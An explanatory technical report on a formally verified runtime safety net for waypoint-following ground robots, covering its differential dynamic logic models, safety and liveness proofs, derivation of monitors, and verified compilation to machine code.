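# A formally verified safety net for waypoint following in ground robots (Bohrer, Tan, Mitsch, Sogokon and Platzer, 2019)

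## What is the safety net for, and what ideas does it rest on?

A formal safety net for a robot is a small program that sits between the robot's driving software and its motors. It checks each steering and acceleration decision against a mathematical model of safe driving, then lets the decision through if the model allows it and brakes if not. "Formal" refers to a computer-checked proof that a robot keeping to the model stays within stated limits. Rose Bohrer, Yong Kiam Tan, Stefan Mitsch, Andrew Sogokon and André Platzer built such a safety net for wheeled robots that drive from one waypoint to the next, and described it in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019). Their waypoints each consist of a target point, the curvature of the path leading to it, and a range that the robot's speed must be within on arrival.

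Engineers mostly gain confidence in driving software by testing it on a real machine or in a simulator. A test can reveal a fault, but only in a situation that someone thought to try. A proof covers every situation that its model describes. However, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that a proof cannot show whether the model is realistic.

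Bohrer and colleagues left the driving software unproved and focused on checking its decisions and braking when a check fails. They did this because control software keeps changing throughout its development and nobody can fully automate the verification of arbitrary programs, so every revision would require more manual proof. The check and the braking are simpler than the driving software, and engineers can often keep them when the software changes, sometimes even when the robot does.

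### The Simplex arrangement

This division of labour goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They were concerned with factories and defence systems whose operators were afraid to change working software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a research department that had found a way to raise a plant's yield with simple changes to the control logic. The line manager did not want the change, because the last attempt to modify that code had brought the whole process down. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem, because a new version has no effect if it runs on a minority of the machines, and a faulty one makes the system fail if it runs on the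 majority.

Simplex lets a new program control the machinery while trusted software monitors it and can take over. Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. They invited spectators to insert bugs into the control program, and found that control performance could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

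Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct and also has a much faster one that nobody has managed to verify. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the list but never add, delete or alter an item, then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final output is correct whatever the fast program does, so even a human could replace the fast program.

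It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but there may be no way to tell whether a single command to a vehicle is the right one. Sha instead considers the state the command would lead to, and accepts a doubtful command as long as the trusted program could still handle that state. He finds the same pattern in the Boeing 777, whose complex main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a simpler controller, based on the long-used control laws of the 747, can handle.

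In the robot's safety net, the untrusted controller proposes steering and acceleration. It can be any program, learned or hand-written, and nobody has proved anything about it. The monitor tests each proposal. If a proposal fails, the fallback brakes at the maximum rate until the robot is safe again, and then the untrusted controller resumes. Steering could sometimes reduce the braking needed, but Bohrer and colleagues kept the fallback as simple as they could.

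The untrusted controller needs no proof because the monitor and the fallback together keep the robot in recoverable states, meaning states from which the fallback can keep it safe. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, the monitor passes a proposal only if the robot will still be in one when the next decision is due. If the monitor blocks the proposal, the fallback takes over and keeps the robot safe. Either way, the next cycle begins in a recoverable state, and the same reasoning applies again. This argument holds however the untrusted controller chooses its proposals, but it requires the monitor and the fallback to be correct. It also requires two of the conditions on Sha's list, that faults in the unverified software do not corrupt the trusted parts and that the trusted parts run on time.

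Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, observe that many earlier papers on Simplex systems simply assume a verified fallback and a correct rule for switching to it. They argue that the safety guarantees do not hold without that verification. Their own architecture allows for an untrusted controller that contains deep neural networks. They also note that if the estimate of recoverable states is too cautious, the system switches to the fallback unnecessarily and performance drops. Bohrer and colleagues addressed the need for verification by deriving their monitor from a model that includes the fallback and that they had proved safe.

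### Hybrid programs and differential dynamic logic

A proof about braking has to cover both the software and the robot's motion. The controller makes decisions at separate instants, and the robot's position changes continuously between them. A hybrid program models both, with discrete control decisions and differential equations for the motion. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is used to state and prove properties of hybrid programs.

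Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, a paper on turning proved models into machine code, introduced a one-dimensional example that also serves in the 2019 article. A robot drives straight towards a wall at distance d. It can set its speed v instantly to any value up to a maximum V, and at most T seconds pass between one decision and the next. In slightly condensed form the model is:

```
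ctrl   ≡  (?d ≥ TV; v := *; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V)  ∪  (v := 0)
plant  ≡  t := 0; {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}
model  ≡  (ctrl; plant)*
```

A semicolon means "and then", ∪ means a choice between two branches, and the star repeats the whole cycle any number of times, including none. A question mark introduces a test, and a run that fails a test ends there and does not count. The assignment v := * gives v an arbitrary value. The controller can therefore always stop, but it can drive only if d ≥ TV, at any speed from 0 to V. "Plant" is the control engineer's word for the physical system. In the plant line, a clock starts at zero, the distance shrinks at the rate v, and the motion lasts for at most T seconds before the controller runs again.

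The threshold TV is the farthest the robot can travel between two decisions. With a top speed of 2 metres per second and a delay of half a second, TV is 1 metre. A robot 1.2 metres from the wall may set off at full speed. Half a second later it is 0.2 metres away, the test fails, and stopping is the only branch left.

The model leaves the speed open, so a proof about it holds for every controller that respects the two tests, however it picks its speeds. This makes such a model suitable for supervising a program whose workings are unknown. V and T are also symbols, so the same proof covers slow and fast robots.

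The safety claim for the example is a single formula:

```
d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ T ≥ 0  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0
```

The formula means that if the robot has not passed the wall at the start, and neither the maximum speed nor the delay is negative, then it still has not passed the wall after every run of the model, with any number of cycles and any choices the tests permit. The square brackets, called the box, mean "after every run".

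There are infinitely many possible runs, so no one can check them one at a time. The proof instead relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. In this example, d ≥ 0 is an invariant. If the controller stops the robot, d does not change. If the controller drives, d was at least V × T beforehand and the robot covers at most V × T, so d is still at least 0. By induction, d ≥ 0 holds for however long the robot runs.

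Real brakes complicate this. A robot one centimetre from the wall at full speed satisfies d ≥ 0, yet it is going to crash, so the invariant has to be stronger than the property one wants to prove. In their proof for stationary obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues require the distance to exceed v²/2b, the stopping distance from speed v at braking rate b. Before the robot may accelerate at rate A, the controller must also allow for the ground it covers during the delay and for braking off the speed it gains meanwhile. The test becomes:

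```
distance  >  v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·v)
```

For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with A and b both 1 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the right-hand side is about 0.6 metres. The two-dimensional model behind the safety net has similar tests for curved paths.

A box formula alone does not show that a robot can reach its goal, because a robot that never moves satisfies it. To express this second property, called liveness, dL has the diamond operator. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that at least one run of the program α ends in a state where φ holds. Suppose the robot in the example should dock at the wall. The matching formula, ⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ d = 0, is false if the robot starts closer than TV to the wall without touching it, because the test for driving keeps failing and the robot stays safe but stuck. Attempting a liveness proof reveals this kind of fault in the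 model. Even a successful proof establishes only that a way to the goal exists, not that the robot will take it, since an untrusted controller that keeps proposing to stand still would pass every check in the example.

### The tools and their authors

The 2019 article draws on tools that several of its five authors, all then at Carnegie Mellon University, had already built. Platzer developed dL, according to the biography in SoS-VO's *Andre Platzer*, and led the development of KeYmaera X, the theorem prover the five used for their proofs. Mitsch was one of Platzer's four co-authors on the 2015 paper that presented KeYmaera X, and the two also wrote the 2016 article on ModelPlex, the method that derives runtime checks from a proved dL model. In 2018, Bohrer, Tan, Mitsch, Platzer and Magnus Myreen of Chalmers University of Technology introduced VeriPhy, the toolchain that carries the proof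 down to machine code. Mitsch submitted the first preprint on the safety net on 12 March 2019, under the title *Blackbox End-to-End Verification of Ground Robot Safety and Liveness* (2019).

### Following waypoints and avoiding obstacles

Bohrer and colleagues define safety in terms of waypoint following. A robot drives safely if it stays within a fixed tolerance ε of the path to its waypoint and obeys the speed limits that come with the waypoint. Their model contains no obstacles. Proving that a robot never hits anything, which is the natural definition of safety, would require assumptions about the things it might hit, such as how many there are and how they move.

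In a 2017 journal article, Mitsch and colleagues had proved collision avoidance directly. Provided that no obstacle exceeds a known top speed, their robot never runs into a stationary obstacle, and if a moving one hits it, the robot has already stopped. Liveness was harder to prove because an unrestricted obstacle can block the robot's path and then move to block the next path the robot finds. They proved it only for motion along a line, in a lane without obstacles and at an intersection where the crossing obstacle must keep moving.

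The model contains no obstacles, so nobody else's behaviour can keep the robot from its goal, and liveness simply means that at every point of the drive, the robot can still reach the waypoint. But avoiding collisions then depends on the planner, the program or person that chooses the waypoints. If the planner lays a path through a wall, a robot that follows it closely and at the right speed passes every check until it hits the wall. The robot can also pass every check and hit a pedestrian who steps onto a path that was clear when the planner chose it, unless the planner reacts with new waypoints.

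Bohrer and colleagues treat planning as a separate problem with its own proofs, and cite a motion planner for road vehicles that Albert Rizaldi and colleagues verified in the proof assistant Isabelle in 2018. A planner that works with the safety net must keep the whole strip around the path free of obstacles, with extra room for the robot's width, because the robot may be anywhere within the tolerance.

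## Which driving decisions does the model allow, and what is proved about them?

The waypoint model repeats the same cycle of control and motion as the one-dimensional example, but the robot moves in a plane, steers, and needs time to change speed. It follows Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and circular arcs.

### Motion in the robot's own frame

Bohrer and colleagues keep the robot at the origin, facing along the positive x-axis, with positive y to its left. A waypoint at (5, 1) is therefore 5 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, and it moves towards the robot as the robot drives. This choice leaves fewer variables in the proof, and it suits real robots, whose sensors measure from the vehicle. The motion equations are:

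```
plant  ≡  t := 0; {x′ = vky − v, y′ = −vkx, t′ = 1, v′ = a  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
```

Here v is the robot's speed, a is its acceleration, and k is the curvature of its path, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. Curvature is positive for a left turn, negative for a right turn and zero for a straight line.

On a straight line, the first two equations reduce to x′ = −v and y′ = 0, so the waypoint approaches at the robot's speed. In a turn, the robot's heading changes at the rate vk, so from its viewpoint the surroundings rotate the other way at the same rate. This adds vky to x′ and −vkx to y′. For example, if the robot takes a left-hand curve of radius 10 metres (k = 0.1) at 2 metres per second, a waypoint at (5, 1) approaches along the x-axis at 1.8 metres per second and moves right at 1 metre per second.

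The clock t works as in the one-dimensional model, and the new condition v ≥ 0 rules out driving in reverse. The motion may end before T seconds have passed, so the model covers decisions made at irregular intervals.

### Widening the arc into a ring

No real robot follows an arc exactly. Bohrer and colleagues therefore treat the waypoint as a disc of radius ε, the goal region, and widen the arc that leads to it into a section of a ring. The formula for this is called Ann, after "annulus", the mathematical word for a ring:

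```
Ann  ≡  |k|ε ≤ 1  ∧  |k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε
```

The second condition means that the robot would pass less than ε from the waypoint if it held its present curvature. In a left turn, the robot circles a centre at (0, 1/k) with radius R = 1/k. If r is the waypoint's distance from that centre, multiplying out the condition gives R − ε < r < R + ε. In the example above, r is about 10.3 metres and R is 10, so the robot would miss the waypoint by about 0.3 metres, within the tolerance of 1 metre. Right turns are the mirror image, and on a straight line the condition becomes |y| < ε, a strip of width 2ε. The first condition, |k|ε ≤ 1, requires the radius of the turn to be at least ε.

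The tolerance ε has to be large enough to cover imperfect steering and any difference between the equations and the real vehicle's motion. An engineer can increase it to allow for bounded sensor error as well, but the theorems assume perfect sensing. A larger ε allows for larger errors, but it also enlarges the goal region, so the vehicle can count as having arrived when it is farther from the waypoint.

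### The tests for waypoints and accelerations

The control step picks a waypoint, a speed range from vl to vh, a curvature and an acceleration:

```
ctrl  ≡  (x, y) := *; [vl, vh] := *; k := *; ?Feas; a := *; ?Go
```

As in the one-dimensional model, the stars allow any value and the tests discard the unsuitable ones. The first test, Feas, concerns the waypoint:

```
Feas  ≡  Ann ∧ x > 0 ∧ 0 ≤ vl < vh ∧ AT ≤ vh − vl ∧ BT ≤ vh − vl
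```

A is the robot's maximum acceleration and B is its maximum braking rate. The waypoint must lie ahead of the robot, inside the ring. An arc of half a circle or more would end level with the robot or behind it, so the software divides such arcs into shorter ones. The last two conditions make the speed range too wide for the robot to cross in one cycle, whether it accelerates or brakes.

The speed range applies only on arrival. A robot far from its waypoint may exceed vh as long as it still has room to slow down, which lets it travel faster and makes the monitor reject fewer decisions. It also makes the proof harder than it would be if the limits applied everywhere. The second test, Go, has to predict whether the robot will still be able to meet the limits after it has carried out the proposed acceleration for a full cycle:

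```
Go  ≡  −B ≤ a ≤ A  ∧  v + aT ≥ 0
    ∧  ( (v ≤ vh ∧ v + aT ≤ vh)
         ∨ (1 + |k|ε)²·(vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − vh²)/(2B)) + ε ≤ ‖(x, y)‖∞ )
    ∧  ( (vl ≤ v ∧ vl ≤ v + aT)
         ∨ (1 + |k|ε)²·(vT + aT²/2 + (vl² − (v + aT)²)/(2A)) + ε ≤ ‖(x, y)‖∞ )
```

The first line restricts the acceleration to what the robot can manage and keeps it from ending the cycle in reverse. The next two lines deal with the upper speed limit. They require that the robot either is within the limit now and will be at the end of the cycle, or has enough distance left to slow down. The distance it needs is the vT + aT²/2 it covers before the next decision, plus the ((v + aT)² − vh²)/(2B) it takes to brake from its new speed to vh, plus ε, because it must finish braking at the edge of the goal region, ε short of the waypoint. The final two lines do the same for a robot that has to speed up to vl.

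On the right-hand side, ‖(x, y)‖∞ is the larger of |x| and |y|. It is never more than the straight-line distance to the waypoint, so the test is conservative.

The factor (1 + |k|ε)² is needed only in curves. An arc along the inside of the ring is shorter than one along the outside, so a robot may have less road left than the length of the central arc. The outer edge is 1 + |k|ε times as long as the centre line, and a waypoint on that edge approaches the robot at 1 + |k|ε times the robot's own speed. Squaring 1 + |k|ε adds further margin. The squared factor is close to 1 for gentle curves or small tolerances, and it is at most 4 because Ann requires |k|ε ≤ 1.

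### A worked example

Suppose a robot drives along a straight path at 10 metres per second towards a waypoint whose speed range is 2 to 5 metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared, at most 0.1 seconds pass between decisions, and the tolerance is 1 metre. If the robot coasts, it can cover 1 metre before the next decision and then needs (10² − 5²)/8 = 9.375 metres to brake to 5 metres per second. With the tolerance added, the robot may coast under Go only if the waypoint is at least 11.375 metres away.

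The table gives the same calculation for full acceleration and full braking, with the result for a waypoint 11 metres ahead. The last column shows the speed at which the robot would enter the goal region if it followed that decision for one cycle and then braked as hard as it could.

| Decision | Distance required by Go | Passes at 11 m? | Speed on entering the goal region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration | 12.415 m | No | 6.0 m/s |
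| Coasting | 11.375 m | No | 5.3 m/s |
| Full braking | 10.375 m | Yes | 4.5 m/s |

Of these three decisions, only braking passes at 11 metres. Any braking rate above about 1.5 metres per second squared is enough, so the robot need not brake at full strength. No decision passes closer than 10.375 metres, because the robot would enter the goal region too fast even under full braking. On a curve of radius 10 metres, the factor is 1.1² = 1.21, and the threshold for full braking rises to about 12.34 metres.

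The lower speed limit can also rule out braking. If the robot is 1.2 metres from the waypoint and moving at 2.2 metres per second, a cycle of full braking would slow it to 1.8 metres per second. Braking then does not satisfy Go, because the robot would have too little room to speed back up to the lower limit before the goal region. With vl set to 0, the lower limit never rules out braking, so the planner has to choose that value if the robot is to be free to stop before the waypoint.

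### The safety theorem

Bohrer and colleagues state safety as follows:

```
A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ ε > 0 ∧ J  →
    [(ctrl; plant)*] ( ‖(x, y)‖ ≤ ε  →  vl ≤ v ≤ vh )
```

Here ‖(x, y)‖ is the straight-line distance. By the theorem, if the condition J holds at the start, the robot is within the speed limits whenever it is inside the goal region, after any number of cycles and for any decisions that pass the tests. This also covers the time between decisions, because the motion can end at any moment up to T. The theorem holds for all positive values of A, B, T and ε.

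The informal definition of safety also requires the robot to stay near its path, but the formula after the box does not. That requirement follows from the invariant J, which includes Ann and also holds after every cycle. The theorem does not cover collision freedom.

To define J, Bohrer and colleagues first introduce a condition for having enough room to change speed:

```
Lim(v₁, v₂, a, x, y)  ≡  v₁ ≤ v₂  ∨  (1 + |k|ε)²·(v₁² − v₂²)/(2a) + ε ≤ ‖(x, y)‖∞

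J  ≡  Ann ∧ 0 ≤ vl < vh ∧ AT ≤ vh − vl ∧ BT ≤ vh − vl
      ∧ Lim(vl, v, A, x, y) ∧ Lim(v, vh, B, x, y)
```

The final term of J, Lim(v, vh, B, x, y), means that the robot is already slow enough or has room to brake to vh before it reaches the goal region. The other Lim term means that it is already fast enough or has room to accelerate to vl. In the worked example, a robot moving at 10 metres per second satisfies J down to 10.375 metres from the waypoint.

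A proof by invariant shows that J holds at the start, that J implies the safety property, and that every cycle preserves J. KeYmaera X proves the first two parts automatically. The first holds because the theorem assumes it. For the second, suppose the robot is inside the goal region, where ‖(x, y)‖∞ is at most ε. If it were faster than vh, Lim would require a positive braking distance plus ε to be at most ε, which is impossible. The same reasoning excludes speeds below vl if v is not negative. The motion equations impose that condition, but the published J does not list it.

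The third part took most of the work. The waypoint may be new in each cycle, so Feas and Go must establish J again, and the motion must then preserve it. Ann remains true because, seen from the robot, the waypoint circles the centre of the turn. Its distance r from that centre does not change, so a waypoint inside the ring stays inside. The equations confirm this, since the derivative of k(x² + y²)/2 − y is −vkx + vkx, which is zero. Differential induction, a proof rule of dL, examines derivatives in this way to show that a condition persists, without solving the equations.

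The speed condition Lim(v, vh, B, x, y) assumes that the robot starts braking now, but the robot may coast or even accelerate until its next decision. A robot already at the limit Lim allows would violate it by coasting for a moment. Bohrer and colleagues therefore had to generalise the condition by hand, and they remark that finding such invariants takes human ingenuity.

Go supplies the missing information because it already includes the distance the robot will cover before the next decision. As the robot moves, less of that distance remains, so the prediction stays true. In the worked example, a robot that starts braking 11 metres away is 10.02 metres away after 0.1 seconds and moving at 9.6 metres per second. At that speed it needs 9.395 metres, so J still holds. If it had coasted, it would have been 10 metres away and needed 10.375 metres, so J would have failed.

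A planner can still set an impossible task, because Feas does not compare speed with distance. For example, a robot moving at 10 metres per second might receive a new waypoint 8 metres straight ahead with a speed limit of 5 metres per second. The waypoint passes Feas, but no acceleration passes Go. In the model the run then ends, so the theorem does not cover what a real robot would do next.

### The liveness theorem

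Bohrer and colleagues also proved that the tests leave the robot a way to its goal:

```
A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ ε > 0 ∧ J  →
    [(ctrl; plant)*] ( v > 0 ∧ x > 0  →
        ⟨(ctrlₐ; plant)*⟩ ( ‖(x, y)‖ ≤ ε ∧ vl ≤ v ≤ vh ) )
```

The program ctrlₐ is the last part of the control step, a := *; ?Go. It chooses an acceleration without changing the waypoint, speed range or curvature. The theorem combines dL's box and diamond operators. However long the robot has been driving, and whatever permitted decisions it has taken (the box), some sequence of permitted accelerations can bring it into the current goal region at a permitted speed (the diamond). This holds as long as the robot is moving forward and has not passed the waypoint.

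The strategy in the proof is to correct the robot's speed first, then hold it until the robot arrives. A robot that is too slow accelerates at A, and one that is too fast brakes at B. J guarantees that these choices satisfy Go. When the robot is too fast, the room that Go requires for full braking is exactly the room that J already guarantees, 10.375 metres in the worked example. The two conditions on the width of the speed range keep the robot from overshooting the range as it corrects its speed. For example, BT is at most vh − vl, so one cycle of braking cannot take the robot from above vh to below vl.

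To show that the strategy finishes, the proof uses progress functions, quantities that keep falling until the robot reaches its target. While the robot is too slow, the progress function is vl − v, which falls at the rate A. While it is too fast, the function is v − vh, which falls at the rate B. Once the speed is right, the robot holds it with a = 0, and the progress function becomes:

```
g  =  x² + y² − ε²
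```

The quantity g is positive outside the goal region and negative inside it. By the motion equations, its derivative is −2vx, so g falls whenever v and x are both positive, which is why the theorem needs its two extra assumptions. The robot also cannot pass the goal region without entering it. When x reaches 0, the waypoint is directly beside the robot and, by Ann, less than ε away, so the robot must already have entered the region.

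The theorem does not cover a robot that has stopped, though it may well be able to start again, or a robot that has driven past its waypoint. It also does not guarantee that the untrusted controller will choose suitable accelerations. With vl = 0, the controller could brake to a halt halfway along the path and stay there without ever failing Go.

### The effort behind the proofs

The safety proof took 279 user interactions with KeYmaera X, and the liveness proof took 589. Most of these were simplifications that helped the automation, and the main human contribution was choosing the invariants and progress functions. The prover carried out the remaining 53,883 steps for safety and 225,607 for liveness automatically. On a 2.4 GHz processor, the finished proof scripts run without user input in 23 seconds for safety and 73 seconds for liveness.

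These figures date from 2019, and AI systems now write large machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof, and its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), by Kabra, Laurent and colleagues including Mitsch and Platzer, is closer to the waypoint model. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write proof scripts for KeYmaera X in an extension of dL that adds opposing players. When a script failed, GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong and tried again.

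GPT-5 proved all five test problems, which did not include the waypoint model. KeYmaera X could not prove any of the five with its own automation. The model calls cost at most $24 per problem. One problem, about a nuclear plant's coolant system, had taken a human expert three days. In another, about predator and prey populations, GPT-5 found the loop invariant itself, the kind of step that had needed human insight in 2019.

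## How does the proof reach the code that runs on a robot?

Both theorems concern a hybrid program, which no computer can run directly because it contains arbitrary choices, exact real numbers and differential equations. With VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues replaced each of these with something a computer can run, and proved at every step that the safety guarantee still holds. The example is again the one-dimensional robot that drives towards a wall.

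### One control cycle

The program that VeriPhy generates starts by reading the constants, here the top speed V and the delay T, and the sensors. If the starting conditions of the safety theorem hold, it enters this loop:

```
until told to stop:
    proposal  :=  untrusted controller (state)
    decision  :=  proposal if it passes the controller monitor, otherwise fallback
    send decision to the motors
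    reading   :=  sensors
    if reading fails the plant monitor: report a violation and leave the loop
    state     :=  reading
```

The controller monitor checks that a proposed decision is one the model allows. The plant monitor checks that the sensed motion agrees with the model's physics. For the one-dimensional model, they are:

```
ctrlMon   ≡  ((d ≥ TV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0)
             ∧ T ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d

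plantMon  ≡  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  ∧  d⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺)
```

A plain letter stands for a value before the step, and a letter with a plus stands for the value after it. The first line of ctrlMon turns the model's two branches, driving and stopping, into conditions on the proposed speed v⁺. The second line requires sensible constants and a clock reset to zero. It also requires the distance to stay the same, since a decision alone cannot move the robot.

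In plantMon, t⁺ is the time since the decision and d⁺ is the new distance reading. The monitor checks that the cycle took no longer than T and that the robot has room to hold its speed for the rest of the T seconds. The robot in the earlier example starts 1.2 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, with T equal to half a second. After 0.3 seconds it should be 0.6 metres from the wall according to the model, but plantMon accepts any reading of at least 0.4 metres. Real sensors would almost never match the predicted 0.6 exactly, so VeriPhy builds the plant monitor from the looser invariants in the safety proof. The formula sets no upper limit on d⁺, so the check also passes if the wall moves away.

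A late cycle also fails the plant monitor. The program clears unused memory at the end of every cycle to keep its running time predictable.

### Deriving the checks by proof

An obvious check would be the safety condition itself, d ≥ 0, but that fails only once the robot has already gone through the wall. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start instead from the question of whether some run of the model could have turned the old values into the new ones. For a control decision in the one-dimensional model, the diamond operator expresses this as:

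```
⟨ctrl⟩ (d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ ∧ t ≤ T)
```

Here ctrl includes the step that resets the clock. KeYmaera X tries to prove the formula, and each proof rule removes a piece of the program. The choice ∪ becomes "or", and the test ?d ≥ TV becomes the condition d ≥ TV. The assignment v := * becomes "there is a speed v such that", and because v has to equal the proposed speed v⁺, v⁺ can replace v.

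At the end, only arithmetic is left to prove. KeYmaera X cannot prove all of it in advance, because some decisions are forbidden. The unproved part becomes the monitor, and the robot completes the proof while it drives by putting in the current numbers. This takes little computation, because the time to evaluate the formula grows only in proportion to its length.

The derivation also proves that the model allows every decision that passes the monitor. VeriPhy adds the plant monitor and the fallback, and produces a proof in KeYmaera X that the whole loop is safe.

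### From real numbers to machine code

Processors store numbers with limited precision, and a rounding error could make a check pass when it should fail. VeriPhy therefore represents each quantity by two 32-bit integers, a lower bound, which it rounds down, and an upper bound, which it rounds up. If a result is too large for 32 bits, the bound becomes infinite.

A comparison between two such intervals can be true, false or unknown. In the slides for their 2018 talk, Bohrer and colleagues give the example of π, stored as the interval from 3 to 4, and e, stored as the interval from 2 to 3. π < e + 3 is true and π < e is false, but π < e + 1 is unknown because both sides lie between 3 and 4. Both monitors treat "unknown" as a failure, so imprecise arithmetic can make the robot brake unnecessarily but cannot let a forbidden decision through.

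KeYmaera X has no notion of machine integers, so Bohrer and colleagues justified this step in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose proof assistant. They proved that whenever the interval calculation gives "true", the formula is true of the underlying real numbers. They also had to transfer the safety proof from KeYmaera X, which exports it in full. A separate program, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, then rechecks it. The proofs ran to about 200,000 steps, and the checker took 6.5 seconds for the one-dimensional example. As Bohrer recounts in *KeYmaera X Verification*, the checker grew out of an earlier Isabelle proof that the theory behind KeYmaera X is sound, and collaborators also proved the theory sound in the proof assistant Coq.

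The last step uses CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct in a third prover, HOL4. VeriPhy translates the loop into a CakeML program. Bohrer and colleagues proved in HOL4 that this program behaves like the interval version, and the compiler's correctness theorem covers the translation to machine code for ARM or x64 processors. Together, the proofs guarantee that the robot stays in a safe state as long as the machine code reports no violation. The only other case they allow is that the program runs out of memory and exits.

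### What still has to be trusted

The guarantee depends on code that connects the program to the robot. VeriPhy generates empty C functions for sensing, acting and calling the untrusted controller, and an engineer fills them with calls to the robot's drivers. If the distance driver returns a wrong number, both monitors use it. The proof treats every reading as exact, although intervals could in principle also represent sensor uncertainty.

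The untrusted controller must also be unable to overwrite the safety net's memory, which was one of Sha's conditions. VeriPhy assumes this isolation but does not enforce it. It also does not fully enforce his condition on timing, because the loop waits for the untrusted controller to respond and the plant monitor detects a delay only after the next sensor reading. If the controller never responded, the safety net would halt too, unless the surrounding code imposed a time limit.

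On the mathematical side, Bohrer and colleagues list:

- the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of well-tested code
- definitions that they translated by hand from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4
- a small parser that reads the exported proofs
- the solver that settles statements of real arithmetic.

The proof checker accepts the solver's answers without checking them. Solvers that produce checkable proofs exist, but the team did not use them because they do not yet scale. The core of KeYmaera X does not have to be trusted, since a false safety proof would get through only if it and the core of Isabelle/HOL both failed.

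### When a check fails

When the controller monitor's check fails, the untrusted controller has output a command that the model doesn't allow, but the robot has not yet acted on it. The invariant still holds and the physics still matches the model, so the safety proof covers the fallback.

A plant-monitor failure means that something the model rules out has already happened. The cycle may have taken too long, the brakes may be weak, or the obstacle may have moved. Proofs about braking rely on the model's physics, so they no longer apply. The 2018 program leaves the loop and returns control to the engineer's code, which can attempt a recovery. The waypoint version brakes and then resumes normal control, again without a guarantee.

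Mitsch and Platzer describe a prediction monitor that recovers part of the guarantee. Before the robot acts, the monitor checks whether the robot would still be safe at the next decision under any deviation from its model up to a fixed bound. If the robot might not be safe, the fallback takes over while it can still keep the robot safe. This requires someone to know the bound, and no monitor can protect a robot that may deviate from its model without limit. VeriPhy's loop does not include this third monitor.

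### Is full braking always an allowed fallback?

VeriPhy's proof requires the fallback's decision to pass the controller monitor whenever the invariant holds. The one-dimensional robot meets this condition trivially, because v⁺ = 0 satisfies ctrlMon at any distance. In the waypoint model, the controller monitor corresponds to Feas and Go, the invariant is J, and the fallback is braking at the maximum rate B. The following check of the condition is this report's own, not a published result. It substitutes a = −B into Bohrer and colleagues' formulas.

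Full braking always passes Go when the robot is above the upper speed limit, but it can fail it near a waypoint whose lower limit is above zero, as it did for the earlier robot that was 1.2 metres from its waypoint and moving at 2.2 metres per second. That robot satisfies J because its speed is already in the permitted range, so full braking does not meet VeriPhy's condition there.

Changing the lower limit to zero removes this conflict but leaves another. Go also requires v + aT ≥ 0, and full braking violates this whenever the robot is slower than BT, which is 0.4 metres per second in the example. A real robot would stop before the cycle ended, so the violation is only formal. Braking at the gentler rate v/T, which brings the robot to rest exactly at the end of the cycle, satisfies the formula. With both changes, a forward-moving or stationary robot that satisfies J passes Go.

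Unlike J, Feas requires the waypoint to be ahead of the robot. Once the robot has driven past its waypoint, no acceleration passes the monitor, and the fallback has to choose a new waypoint. A waypoint straight ahead, with a lower limit of zero and enough room to slow down, works if the fallback also uses the gentler rate at low speed. A new waypoint alone does not help a robot moving slower than BT. Choosing a new waypoint also creates a planning problem, because nobody has checked the path to it for obstacles.

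While the waypoint is ahead, the strategy from the liveness proof would pass Go with the speed limits unchanged. However, it sometimes accelerates, which is unusual for an emergency measure. Bohrer et al. (2019) describe the fallback only as maximum braking and report that VeriPhy's automatic proof succeeded, so the implemented fallback or monitor may differ from the printed formulas.

### The test on a real robot

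Bohrer and colleagues used VeriPhy to generate safety nets for a train controller, straight-line motion with acceleration, and the one-dimensional robot. In 2018 they tested the one-dimensional robot's safety net on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer, to find out whether the monitors would be fast enough and whether they would raise too many false alarms.

The robot has two motors and a laser distance sensor whose readings are off by up to 3 centimetres. At its top speed of 25 centimetres per second, it needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop. In the model, the robot stops instantly, so the team built this margin into the sensed distance. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly spent reading the sensor through a Python driver. The team measured distance in micrometres, and the largest value, 75 centimetres, fits into 20 of the 32 bits.

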